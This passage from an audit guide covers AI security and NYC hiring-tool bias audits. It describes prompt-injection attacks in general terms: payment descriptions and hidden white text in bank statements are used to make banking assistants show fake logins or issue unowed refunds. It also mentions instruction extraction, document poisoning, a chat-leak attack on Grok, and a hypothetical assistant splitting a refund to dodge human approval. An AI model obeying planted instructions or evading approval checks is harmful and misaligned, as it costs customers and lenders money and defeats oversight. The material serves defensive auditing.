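*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a similar attack, tested on a real product at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent 0.02 euros to an account and put instructions in the payment description. When the account holder asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and displayed a fake request to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could refer to the customer's real payments.

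Bunq's existing filters caught a crude version of the attack, but a more careful one looked like an ordinary payment description when read by itself. Bunq has since changed the assistant, and the testers confirmed that the changes fixed the problem. This was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme mention no customer who lost money. Their company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to stress the limits of filters.

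An audit of Bunq's assistant should have examined the control over which data reach the model. A conventional auditor would have had little reason to worry about payment descriptions, which banks have stored and displayed for years. An auditor of the assistant should ask whether it needs them to answer the customer and, if it does, whether its replies can contain links to sites the bank doesn't control.

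Criminals have started to try this too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose the lender installs a filter that catches 95% of documents with hidden instructions, and the model ignores the instructions in 80% of those that get through. An attempt then succeeds 1% of the time, since 5% of 20% is 1%. If a vendor demonstrated this defence with ten malicious documents, there would be a 90% chance that none of them worked.

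An attacker can try more than ten times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

| Attempts | Chance of a success at 1% per attempt | Chance at 0.1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

If a defence becomes ten times as good, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, but a program could make those attempts overnight.

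Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. For example, one document in 100 might work every time while the other 99 never do. An attacker who keeps resending one of the 99 will always fail, but one who finds the working document can reuse it or post it online. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

The lender can make repeated attempts harder by refusing files from an account after five suspicious uploads. An attacker with one account then has roughly a 5% chance of success instead of 63%. This limit works better for the lender than for a free chat service, because the lender checks customers' identities before opening an account. But it also blocks honest customers whose documents confuse the filter, so the auditor should ask how they regain access.

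### A limit that the model can't override

A filter makes an attack less likely to work, while a limit in the payment software restricts how much a successful attack can cost, whatever text the model has read. Vassilev and colleagues describe this approach, in which designers assume that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output, and they build the rest of the system to cope with it.

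The auditor can test such a limit without inventing an attack. She removes the model from a copy of the system and sends requests to the payment software in its place. She first asks for a 50-euro refund of a fee the customer paid. She then asks for a refund of 50.01 euros, a second refund of the same fee, a refund of a fee the customer never paid, and a refund to somebody else's account. The software should accept the first request and refuse the other four.

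If the payment software passes the test, the result holds for every document an attacker could write, because the software never reads the document. The results of a filter test hold only for documents similar to the ones the auditor tried, and an attacker will look for something different. A filter can also fail together with the model it protects, because many filters are themselves language models, and as Vassilev and colleagues point out, attackers can fool those too.

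The limit has to match the attack, though. The lender's 50-euro cap would have let the 15-euro refund through. The refund review could have caught it if the lender had flagged every refund that followed an upload and held the money until a person approved it. If a fifth of the assistant's 10,000 monthly refunds follow an upload, reviewing those 2,000 would take about 67 hours a month at two minutes each. The lender could reduce this by letting the software release any refund it can confirm from the customer's account and the fee table alone.

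The lender could also cap the daily total. If the assistant normally refunds 6,000 euros a day, a cap of 9,000 limits the damage on any day to 9,000 euros. But an attacker who uses up the cap forces honest customers to wait for a member of staff.

Outside limits also have weaknesses. The auditor still has to check that nobody switched them off. No payment rule would have stopped Bunq's assistant from displaying a fake login request, although a rule that removes outside links from replies might have made the message harmless. The filter is still worth having because it means fewer attacks reach the limit. But if the lender has a filter and no limit, the auditor shouldn't conclude that the risk of fraudulent refunds is under control.

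### Permissions, inventory and logs

Conventional access reviews already cover programs as well as people, but an AI assistant needs closer review because outsiders can influence how it uses its access. In a draft outline for adapting SP 800-53, NIST (2026) extends least privilege, the principle of granting only necessary access, to AI agents. It also suggests giving each service that runs a model its own identity.

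Suppose the lender's assistant uses the same account as a program that writes nightly reports on all customers. The account has an owner and a documented purpose, so it passes the access review. But a misled assistant could still fetch any customer's payslip, and the log wouldn't show which program had opened the file. The lender could instead issue a temporary pass for each conversation, limited to the records of the customer in that conversation. The auditor would test this by using one customer's pass to request another customer's file.

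The asset register needs some unfamiliar entries. The supplier holds the weights, so the lender records only the model version it rents and who is responsible for it. The lender should also list the standing instructions, because customers may be able to read them. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a few fixed questions extracted more than 60% of such instructions for certain combinations of models and data. The auditor should therefore search the instructions for passwords, internal phone numbers and anything else the lender wouldn't publish.

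**Retrieval data** are the documents a system looks up before it replies, such as the lender's fee rules. Anyone who can edit them can change what the assistant tells customers. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a single planted document was enough to manipulate a system's answers. If 40 people can edit the lender's help pages that the assistant reads, the auditor should treat all 40 as able to change the assistant's answers.

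Logs need more detail than usual. An investigator who opens the bank statement with the white type will see an ordinary statement, so the log has to contain the text that the document reader extracted and passed to the model. It should also record the model version, the assistant's request to the refund tool and the payment software's response. The log will then contain many salaries and account numbers, so the lender has to protect it as carefully as the original documents and decide when to delete it.

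### Changes, suppliers and repairs

An auditor normally tests change management by picking, for example, 25 changes and checking that someone approved and tested each one. The supplier replaced the model without anyone at the lender having to do anything, so the most important change of the year isn't on the list, and the lender could still pass this test. NIST's outline warns that even minor configuration changes can significantly alter how a predictive model behaves, and recommends checking for vulnerabilities again after significant changes to a model. The auditor should start from the version numbers in the log and ask for the tests run after each new version appeared. If the supplier allows customers to stay on a fixed version, the lender can at least choose when to switch.

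The supplier may have a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. These can be good evidence about its servers and staff, but they don't normally cover whether its model follows instructions hidden in a bank statement. A SOC 2 report may also list controls that the customer has to operate, such as protecting the keys that give access to the service. The lender's auditor should check that the lender is operating those controls.

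If the lender downloaded a model to run on its own servers, it would need to verify where the file came from. A digital fingerprint can show that the file is the one the developer published, but not whether someone tampered with the training data before the developer used it. NIST's catalogue includes this kind of tampering among its supply-chain attacks.

Repair may be the hardest control to audit in the usual way. A typical criterion is that the lender fixes every serious vulnerability within 30 days. That works for a faulty web server, because the lender can install the manufacturer's patch. But Megas and colleagues point out that some weaknesses are inherent to an AI model or its training data, and therefore hard to remove. Under the 30-day rule, the lender would either fail every month or, worse, block one suspicious phrase and mark the vulnerability as closed. A better criterion would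 allow the weakness to stay open, provided that it has an owner, a limit that contains it, a recent test of that limit and a date for the next review.

Even when a flaw can be fixed, the customer may have to wait for the fix. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that a researcher had found a way to make Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant, leak users' chats to an outsider. The researcher had given warning in June, but the attack still worked when the article was published. An auditor of a company that uses such an assistant should check which outside addresses the assistant can contact. If it can contact only a short list of approved addresses, it has far fewer ways to send data to an outsider, whether or not the supplier has fixed the model.

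In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The agency presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

### Penetration tests and incident response

In an ordinary penetration test, one successful attack is a finding, and the tester tries again after the repair. One successful attack on the assistant is also a finding, but a series of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks. If a tester makes 200 varied attempts to obtain a wrongful refund and all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the same calculation as in the fee tests. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

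Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could find. A penetration test report should therefore include the number of attempts, the hours spent, the model version, and what the tester knew about the system beforehand. If a tester spent two days on the assistant without seeing its standing instructions, the lender has learned little about what an attacker could do with two months and a former employee's notes.

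Incident response also changes, because the assistant keeps acting while staff discuss what to do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends mechanisms for quickly blocking, containing or shutting down an AI agent. It also recommends verifying that the containment works before the agent resumes. This US guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

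The auditor could call the lender's night desk during an agreed drill and ask the person on duty to stop all automatic refunds. The plan fails if that person has to wake an engineer to do it. Closing the whole chat would also stop the refunds, but customers with urgent questions would get no help, so a separate switch for the refund tool is better.

Recovery can also fail if staff restore the assistant from a backup but leave the malicious bank statement in the folder, because the assistant may read it again. Staff have to isolate the file and search the logs for every conversation in which the assistant read it. They should also look for similar files from other customers.

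### What NIST offers for AI security

The lender's auditor can use three NIST documents or projects to find AI-specific questions, although two of them are unfinished.

The attack catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, numbered AI 100-2, is the most complete. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For generative AI, it has five groups:

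- attacks that make a system unavailable
- attacks that make its output untrustworthy
- attacks that expose private information
- misuse, where someone gets around a model's restrictions
- attacks through the supply chain.

Each kind of attack has a number, which an auditor can cite in a finding so that later auditors know exactly what was tested. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition as SP 2400-102, with comments due by December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately, so it is more relevant to an assistant that can refund fees. Until it is final, the auditor should cite the 2025 edition and use the draft for ideas.

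The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The first area is the one relevant to the assistant. The third concerns the whole company, which an attacker might target by using AI to write convincing emails to the lender's payments team, for example. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. An auditor can use the profile to check whether she has missed a subject, but she would have to write her own criteria, as she did for Govern 1.6.

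SP 800-53 overlays, which adapt the catalogue's general controls to one kind of system, will be more detailed. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. It plans overlays for five use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

In October, the project's page did not have a full draft of any of the five overlays. It listed a concept paper from August 2025 and the outline from January 2026, which covers only predictive systems. NIST had intended to publish the first two drafts by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. For now, the outline offers the auditor some help with the fraud-detection model but less with the lender's assistant, which would need the overlays for generative assistants and single agents.

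### Planning attacks with OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

A tester with five days needs a shorter list than NIST's catalogue. *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026), an opinion article by a member of an ISACA working group, encourages security teams to explore emerging AI security frameworks. Two free resources are particularly useful for planning tests.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes top-ten lists of risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first and includes "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for AI agents, with risks such as tool misuse and abuse of an agent's identity.

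MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of case studies and of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used equivalent for conventional attacks. ATLAS helps a tester plan a sequence of steps, whereas OWASP's lists name risks. An attacker might first find out which files the assistant accepts, then get an instruction past the filter, trigger a refund, and move the money before anyone notices. The tester can check at each step whether a control would have stopped or detected the attack.

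For each OWASP risk, the lender's tester should either write a test or record why the risk doesn't apply. One risk on the 2025 list is uncontrolled consumption of computing resources. The lender pays its supplier by the amount of text the model processes, so the tester could upload a 2,000-page document and see whether anything stops the assistant from processing all of it.

Neither resource has a pass mark, so a vendor's claim that its product "covers the OWASP Top 10" could mean only that someone tried one attack of each kind. Both resources change as new attacks appear, so the test plan should name the edition or the date of access, and the next auditor should check for a newer one.

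### Ordinary security or a separate discipline?

Some people argue that an AI system is just another software component, which existing security practice can handle. The lender's case strongly supports this view. The confused deputy problem is decades old, and the strongest defences against the white text were a payment limit, narrow permissions and human approval, none of which requires knowledge of machine learning. The testers discussed similar changes with Bunq: showing the model fewer payment descriptions, restricting outside links and monitoring the replies.

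Parts of NIST's project are consistent with this view. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* page describes managing AI risks with methods similar to those for any software. In the January outline, NIST worked through 11 controls as examples. It added explanations to all 11 and recommended a schedule for one, but didn't change the wording of any requirement.

The opposing view is that AI needs its own security discipline, because the same practices give different results when applied to a language model. The concept paper for the overlays, as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), describes AI risks as "distinct from traditional software". An auditor who checked only the moderate baseline would have skipped six of the 11 controls in the outline. Megas and colleagues add that AI vulnerabilities tend to be harder to predict, verify and diagnose than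 those of other systems.

NIST's outline is not enough to determine what AI changes in a security audit, because its 11 controls are only examples and concern predictive systems. For one control, NIST compares detecting unauthorised commands to detecting database attacks. This comparison is less helpful for a language model because it can't separate commands from data.

On balance, AI changes the testing in a security audit more than the defences, which are mostly ordinary. An experienced security auditor can judge the payment limit, but she may accept ten failed attacks as proof that a filter works, or overlook a model change that nobody at the lender made. This is a reason to add an AI specialist to her team, but a weak reason to commission a separate AI security audit. With separate audits, the AI testers might examine the model and the security auditors the servers, while nobody examined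 the refund tool that connects them.

### Harm without an attacker

Even a flawless security audit would miss much of what can go wrong with the assistant. Security auditors look for threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, usually with an attacker in mind. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude failures that occur without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, and Megas and colleagues exclude everything beyond cybersecurity. For example, the assistant could misquote the late fee to 40 customers a month without anyone breaking in or any data leaking.

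SOC 2 goes a little further because a company can choose to include "processing integrity", which covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. An auditor who tested this might find the double refunds. But only the security criteria are compulsory, so the lender should check which categories a report covers before relying on it.

The three agencies' guidance classes some harms without an attacker as "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards, such as making unauthorised payments. Under the agencies' definitions, the refund that followed the instruction in white type isn't primarily a control incident, because an attacker supplied the instruction. If the assistant split a 100-euro refund into two payments of 50 to avoid asking for approval, without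 being told to, that probably would be one. A misquoted fee is probably neither a control incident nor a security incident.

The lender therefore needs a response plan that doesn't depend on finding an attacker. NIST reached a similar position after its workshop in May, and its report on managing AI incidents covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. For the misquoted fees, the plan should name someone who can correct the fee table, find the affected customers in the log and cancel their late charges without waiting for the security team to confirm an attack, since that confirmation may never come.

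## Auditing a hiring tool for discrimination

The fee tests gave the lender one failure rate for all its customers. If the assistant misquotes fees in 1% of conversations overall but in 5% of those with customers who write in a second language, the overall rate does not show the difference. An auditor looking for discrimination therefore has to compare failure rates between groups of people.

New York City requires such a comparison for some hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening people with certain tools unless an independent auditor has examined their results by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, which has given researchers and state auditors time to check how well it works.

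### Which tools need an audit

Suppose the employer with the CV-screening tool is hiring for an office in New York. Whether it needs an audit depends largely on how its recruiters use the tool. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other simplified output, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially" to three situations:

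- recruiters rely on the output alone
- they give it more weight than any other criterion
- they use it to overrule a conclusion from other factors, such as a person's opinion.

The employer needs an audit if the tool's score counts for 40% of the decision and the interview and work experience count for 30% each. If the score and the interview count for half each, then on a plain reading the employer doesn't need one, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. This test is narrower than the EU's draft guidelines, under which material influence on a decision may be enough.

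The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. According to DCWP's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer that uses AI to search a CV database for people to invite to apply doesn't need an audit of that search.

### What the employer has to do

The employer is responsible for having the tool audited each year. The vendor can arrange one audit for many customers, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on other companies' data only if it has contributed its own. DCWP doesn't approve auditors. Its rules only exclude people who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and people who work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either.

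Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, but it can keep the full audit private. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date the employer began using the tool, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It also includes the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown.

Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation, if one is available. DCWP's rules don't require employers to provide an alternative process, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)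 describes the option to request one as a right to "opt out".

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool for 30 days could therefore cost up to $44,000, plus penalties for any missing notices.

### Working out the impact ratio

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the CV tool selects 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women, the rates are 30% and 22%, and the women's impact ratio is 22/30, or 0.73.

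Auditors often compare this ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" from US federal guidelines on hiring. Federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The threshold is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

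The ratio doesn't show whether a difference could be due to chance. A common check is to divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which measures how much such differences typically vary by chance. The result is called *z*. In the example, the tool selected 186 of 700 applicants overall, or 26.6%, so the standard error is √(0.266 × 0.734 × (1/400 + 1/300)), or about 0.034. Dividing the difference of 0.08 by 0.034 gives a *z* of about 2.4. Chance alone would produce a *z* above 2 in either direction about one time in 20, and one of 2.4 or more about one time in 55.

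| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | *z* | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 400 | 66 of 300 | 0.73 | 2.4 | No |
| 12 of 40 | 7 of 32 | 0.73 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,850 of 10,000 | 0.95 | 2.3 | No |

With 40 men and 32 women, chance would produce a gap this large more than four times in ten. With 10,000 of each, the gap is probably real even though the ratio is well above 0.8. An auditor should therefore report the counts, which the law requires, and a significance test, which it does not, alongside each ratio.

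Small groups can also distort every other group's ratio. DCWP's rules include an invented example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Two groups share the highest rate, 75%, and one of them has only four members, all Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four scored above the overall median. If the fourth had too, the highest rate would have been 100%, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%.

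### Tools that give scores

The "culture fit" example uses the median because the rules use it for tools that score people instead of selecting them. The auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median for all applicants, then divides that share by the highest group's share.

An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a difference at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, who are 16 men and four women, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that the median measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, which carries out these audits and would have to use the method they criticised.

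The employer's auditor can solve this by asking where recruiters actually set the cutoff and calculating the ratio there.

### What a good ratio can hide

A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 in any large sample, but it would be useless for finding good employees. The ratio doesn't measure accuracy, so to find out whether the tool works, an auditor has to compare its scores with something else, such as later job performance.

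**Disability and age** don't appear in the required calculations either. A tool that marks down long gaps in employment might reject many people who have been ill, and the published summary wouldn't show it. The auditor could remove the gaps from a sample of CVs, put the CVs through the tool again and see whose scores change.

The ratio also leaves out people who never applied. If 100 women see that the process includes an automated video interview and give up, they aren't among the 300 in the calculation. To detect this, the employer would have to compare how many people of each sex start an application with how many finish it.

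Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women at one employer, so women's selection rate is 0.5 times men's. The vendor adds data from other employers, where the tool selected 600 of 2,000 men and 600 of 2,000 women. The combined ratio is 0.95, and the employer can publish that figure as its own.

Some of these gaps come from choices the rules leave to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or how much access the auditor should have. Auditors can also do more than calculate the required ratios, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes audits under this law that add criteria on governance and risk assessment.

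### What researchers found in the published audits

Few audits appeared at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites Groves and colleagues, who counted 19 in the law's first six months. Wright and colleagues had found 13 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates at the time of their study.

The largest study is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The city had no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They looked for every report published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44, containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and position. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies.

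They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Many of the companies without a known audit may still have complied with the law, because not all such software ranks or rejects people, and some companies may have no covered jobs in New York.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the 386 ratios in their reports were above 0.8, because an audit can contain many ratios. DCWP's sample tables have 23 per audit: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 60% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, particularly if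 it concerns a small group.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change the results. Their method can also be applied to another invented example in DCWP's rules, in which a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.84, but the race or sex of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all.

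Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits that gave enough information could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers instead assumed that applicants with missing data were split among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants. The true effect is unknown, but an auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many applicants with missing data the tool selected.

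Some of the data that did exist was useless. About 16% of the reports used "test data", which the rules allow when there is too little real data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so readers could learn nothing about the tool from the results. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from the same analyses. Pooling data across companies is legal, but a reader of one company's audit couldn't tell how much of the data came from that company.

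Two of the researchers' recommendations, naming the tool's version and keeping old audits online, would help any employer that orders such an audit. The employer should also say which job the results concern. The law doesn't explicitly require this, and the researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits.

Gerchick and one co-author work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stronger rules on hiring tools. They published their data and code, so others can check the counts. Their sample includes only the audits they found, and they expect they missed some.

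### The Comptroller's check on the city

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the audit concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". The Comptroller's earlier audits had criticised the city's and state's own use of AI.

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

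These are potential violations, and DCWP declined to investigate all of them fully, so the real number is uncertain. The 32 companies came from Cornell University and ACLU lists of employers with published audits, so they had at least tried to comply. The comparison shows that DCWP missed likely faults in the documents it read, but not how many employers had published nothing.

The state auditors also tested whether a complaint would reach the agency. They called 311, the city's information line, and posed as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Most of the test calls never entered the records as complaints about hiring tools.

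In its reply, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

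The reply is unconvincing on the main point. An agency that depends on complaints can't infer much from receiving few of them when its phone line loses three-quarters of the test calls.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DCI also produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, including the HireVue audits with matching results. However, DCI's account of the Comptroller's main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

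### Why the law achieved so little

The main weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. If recruiters say they give the interview as much weight as the score, the employer can conclude it needs no audit, and nobody outside the company will see the reasoning. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance." An employer with no audit on its website may have broken the law, may use no such tool, or may use one in a way the law doesn't cover.

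An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 also gives a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit. An employer that decides it is exempt avoids this risk by publishing nothing, and it has little reason to fear a penalty as long as DCWP rarely looks for violations.

Complaints are a poor way to find such employers. DCWP asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, but if an employer never sent the required notice, an applicant may not know that it used one. A better method would be to identify employers from vendors' customer lists or job advertisements and ask them how they use the software. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the agency before they use a tool.

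DCWP was also an odd choice to enforce the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed.

Finally, auditors often lack the data for a sound comparison. They need to know applicants' race and sex, and DCWP forbids them to infer this information when it is missing, for instance from names. The rule prevents wrong guesses from distorting the results but leaves the data incomplete.

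### What can be said in the law's favour

Mayuga defended an "education-first" approach. DCWP had held public hearings and round tables with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups, and she said its rules tried to balance businesses' needs with applicants' rights. These steps show that DCWP made an effort, but not that hiring became fairer.

A better argument is that the law made some information public for the first time. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the country. Without the duty to publish, Gerchick and colleagues would have had little to study, and other lawmakers couldn't have learned from the faults the researchers found.

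It is unknown whether any tool became less biased. The researchers found reports for both 2023 and 2024 in only 13 cases. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and the lack of version numbers made it hard to tell whether a tool had changed.

Enforcement may improve. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. With more staff, DCWP could check published summaries properly. But to find employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt, it would have to visit companies that have published nothing and watch how recruiters use the scores.

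## Reporting the result and keeping it current

Readers of New York's published bias audits often couldn't tell which job the results concerned. The lender's auditor should write for people who didn't take part in the audit, such as the risk manager of a partner bank. They need to know what she tested, what she found, how sure she is, and which changes would make her conclusion outdated.

### Writing a finding

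Auditors commonly write a finding in five parts: the criterion, what they found, the cause, the consequence and the recommended action. If the cause is left out, a lender, for example, may correct one case without fixing the underlying fault.

For the assistant's permission to refund fees, a full finding might read:

> Finding 1, graded critical, is that the assistant can refund fees that the lender doesn't owe. Under the lender's refund policy, the assistant may refund a fee only if the customer paid it, the lender had no right to charge it, and nobody has refunded it already. The payment software checks the amount and the account, but not whether the lender owes the money. On 12 October 2026 the auditors sent test requests straight to a copy of this software. It refused a refund of 50.01 euros and a refund to another person's account, but it accepted a second refund of the same fee and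 a refund of a fee the customer had never paid. The auditors also uploaded 40 bank statements with hidden instructions to the assistant, and three of them produced a refund of a correctly charged 15-euro fee. They then compared all 12,000 refunds that followed an upload between April and September with the customers' accounts, and found 31, worth 690 euros in total, where the lender had owed nothing. Nobody is responsible for checking that a refund is due. The payments team relied on the assistant to check, and the assistant's engineers relied on the payment software. When the lender raised the limit from 30 to 50 euros, its change form covered only the amount. Anyone who can put text into a customer's document may be able to trigger refunds of up to 50 euros each, and nothing limits their number. Losses so far are small, but other people could copy a document that works. The auditors recommend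 that the lender hold every refund that follows an upload, starting today, until a person approves it. They also recommend that by 30 November the payment software refuse any refund that the customer's account and the fee table don't support. The head of payments is responsible for both changes, and the auditors will repeat the tests before closing the finding.

The auditor reports 31 wrong refunds rather than 31 attacks because the records don't show why the assistant made them. In the last part of the finding, she states what the software has to achieve and leaves the design to the lender's engineers, so that she won't be auditing her own work next year. In a certification audit, she would have to leave out the cause and the recommendation.

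The auditor should show the lender a draft before she issues the report. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. If the payments team proves that a manager approved five of the 31 refunds as goodwill payments, the auditor changes the figure to 26. She refuses if the team asks her to change "critical" to "high" because the board will be upset. She can print the lender's reply below the finding so that readers see any disagreement.

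### Grading findings

Grades tell the lender what to fix first. The lender and the auditor might agree on this scale before fieldwork:

| Grade | Meaning | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Serious harm is happening or could start at any time | Contain it the same day |
| High | A control that the lender relies on doesn't work | 30 days |
| Medium | A control works but has gaps | 90 days |
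| Low | A weakness with little effect so far | Until the next audit |

Many reports also give an overall score, which can hide a serious failure. Suppose the auditor scores ten areas from 1 to 5. The lender gets 1 for refunds, because a stranger can take its money, and 5 in the other nine areas, so its average is 4.6, or 92%. A second lender gets 4 in every area and averages 80%, so the first lender looks better.

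A better summary gives the number of findings in each grade and limits the overall conclusion based on the most severe open finding. The lender then can't be rated "satisfactory" while a critical finding is unresolved.

Minor findings can also combine into a serious one. Suppose the supplier's notices go to an employee who has left, nobody compares version numbers in the log, and the retest procedure has no owner. Each fault alone might deserve a "low", but together they mean that the lender wouldn't notice a new model, which is at least a "high". The auditor should look for findings with a shared cause before she settles the grades.

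### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two strengths of conclusion, and the lender's auditor can use them too. One is **reasonable assurance**, where the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and then states the conclusion positively, such as "In our opinion, the lender complied with its refund policy in all material respects." "Material" means important enough to affect a reader's decision.

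For **limited assurance**, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The conclusion is worded negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the lender did not comply in all material respects."

For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the payments team, compare monthly refund totals and follow up on anything unusual. For reasonable assurance, she would also attack the refund tool, test the payment software and trace a sample of refunds to the payment records. Neither term stands for a fixed percentage, and even reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee.

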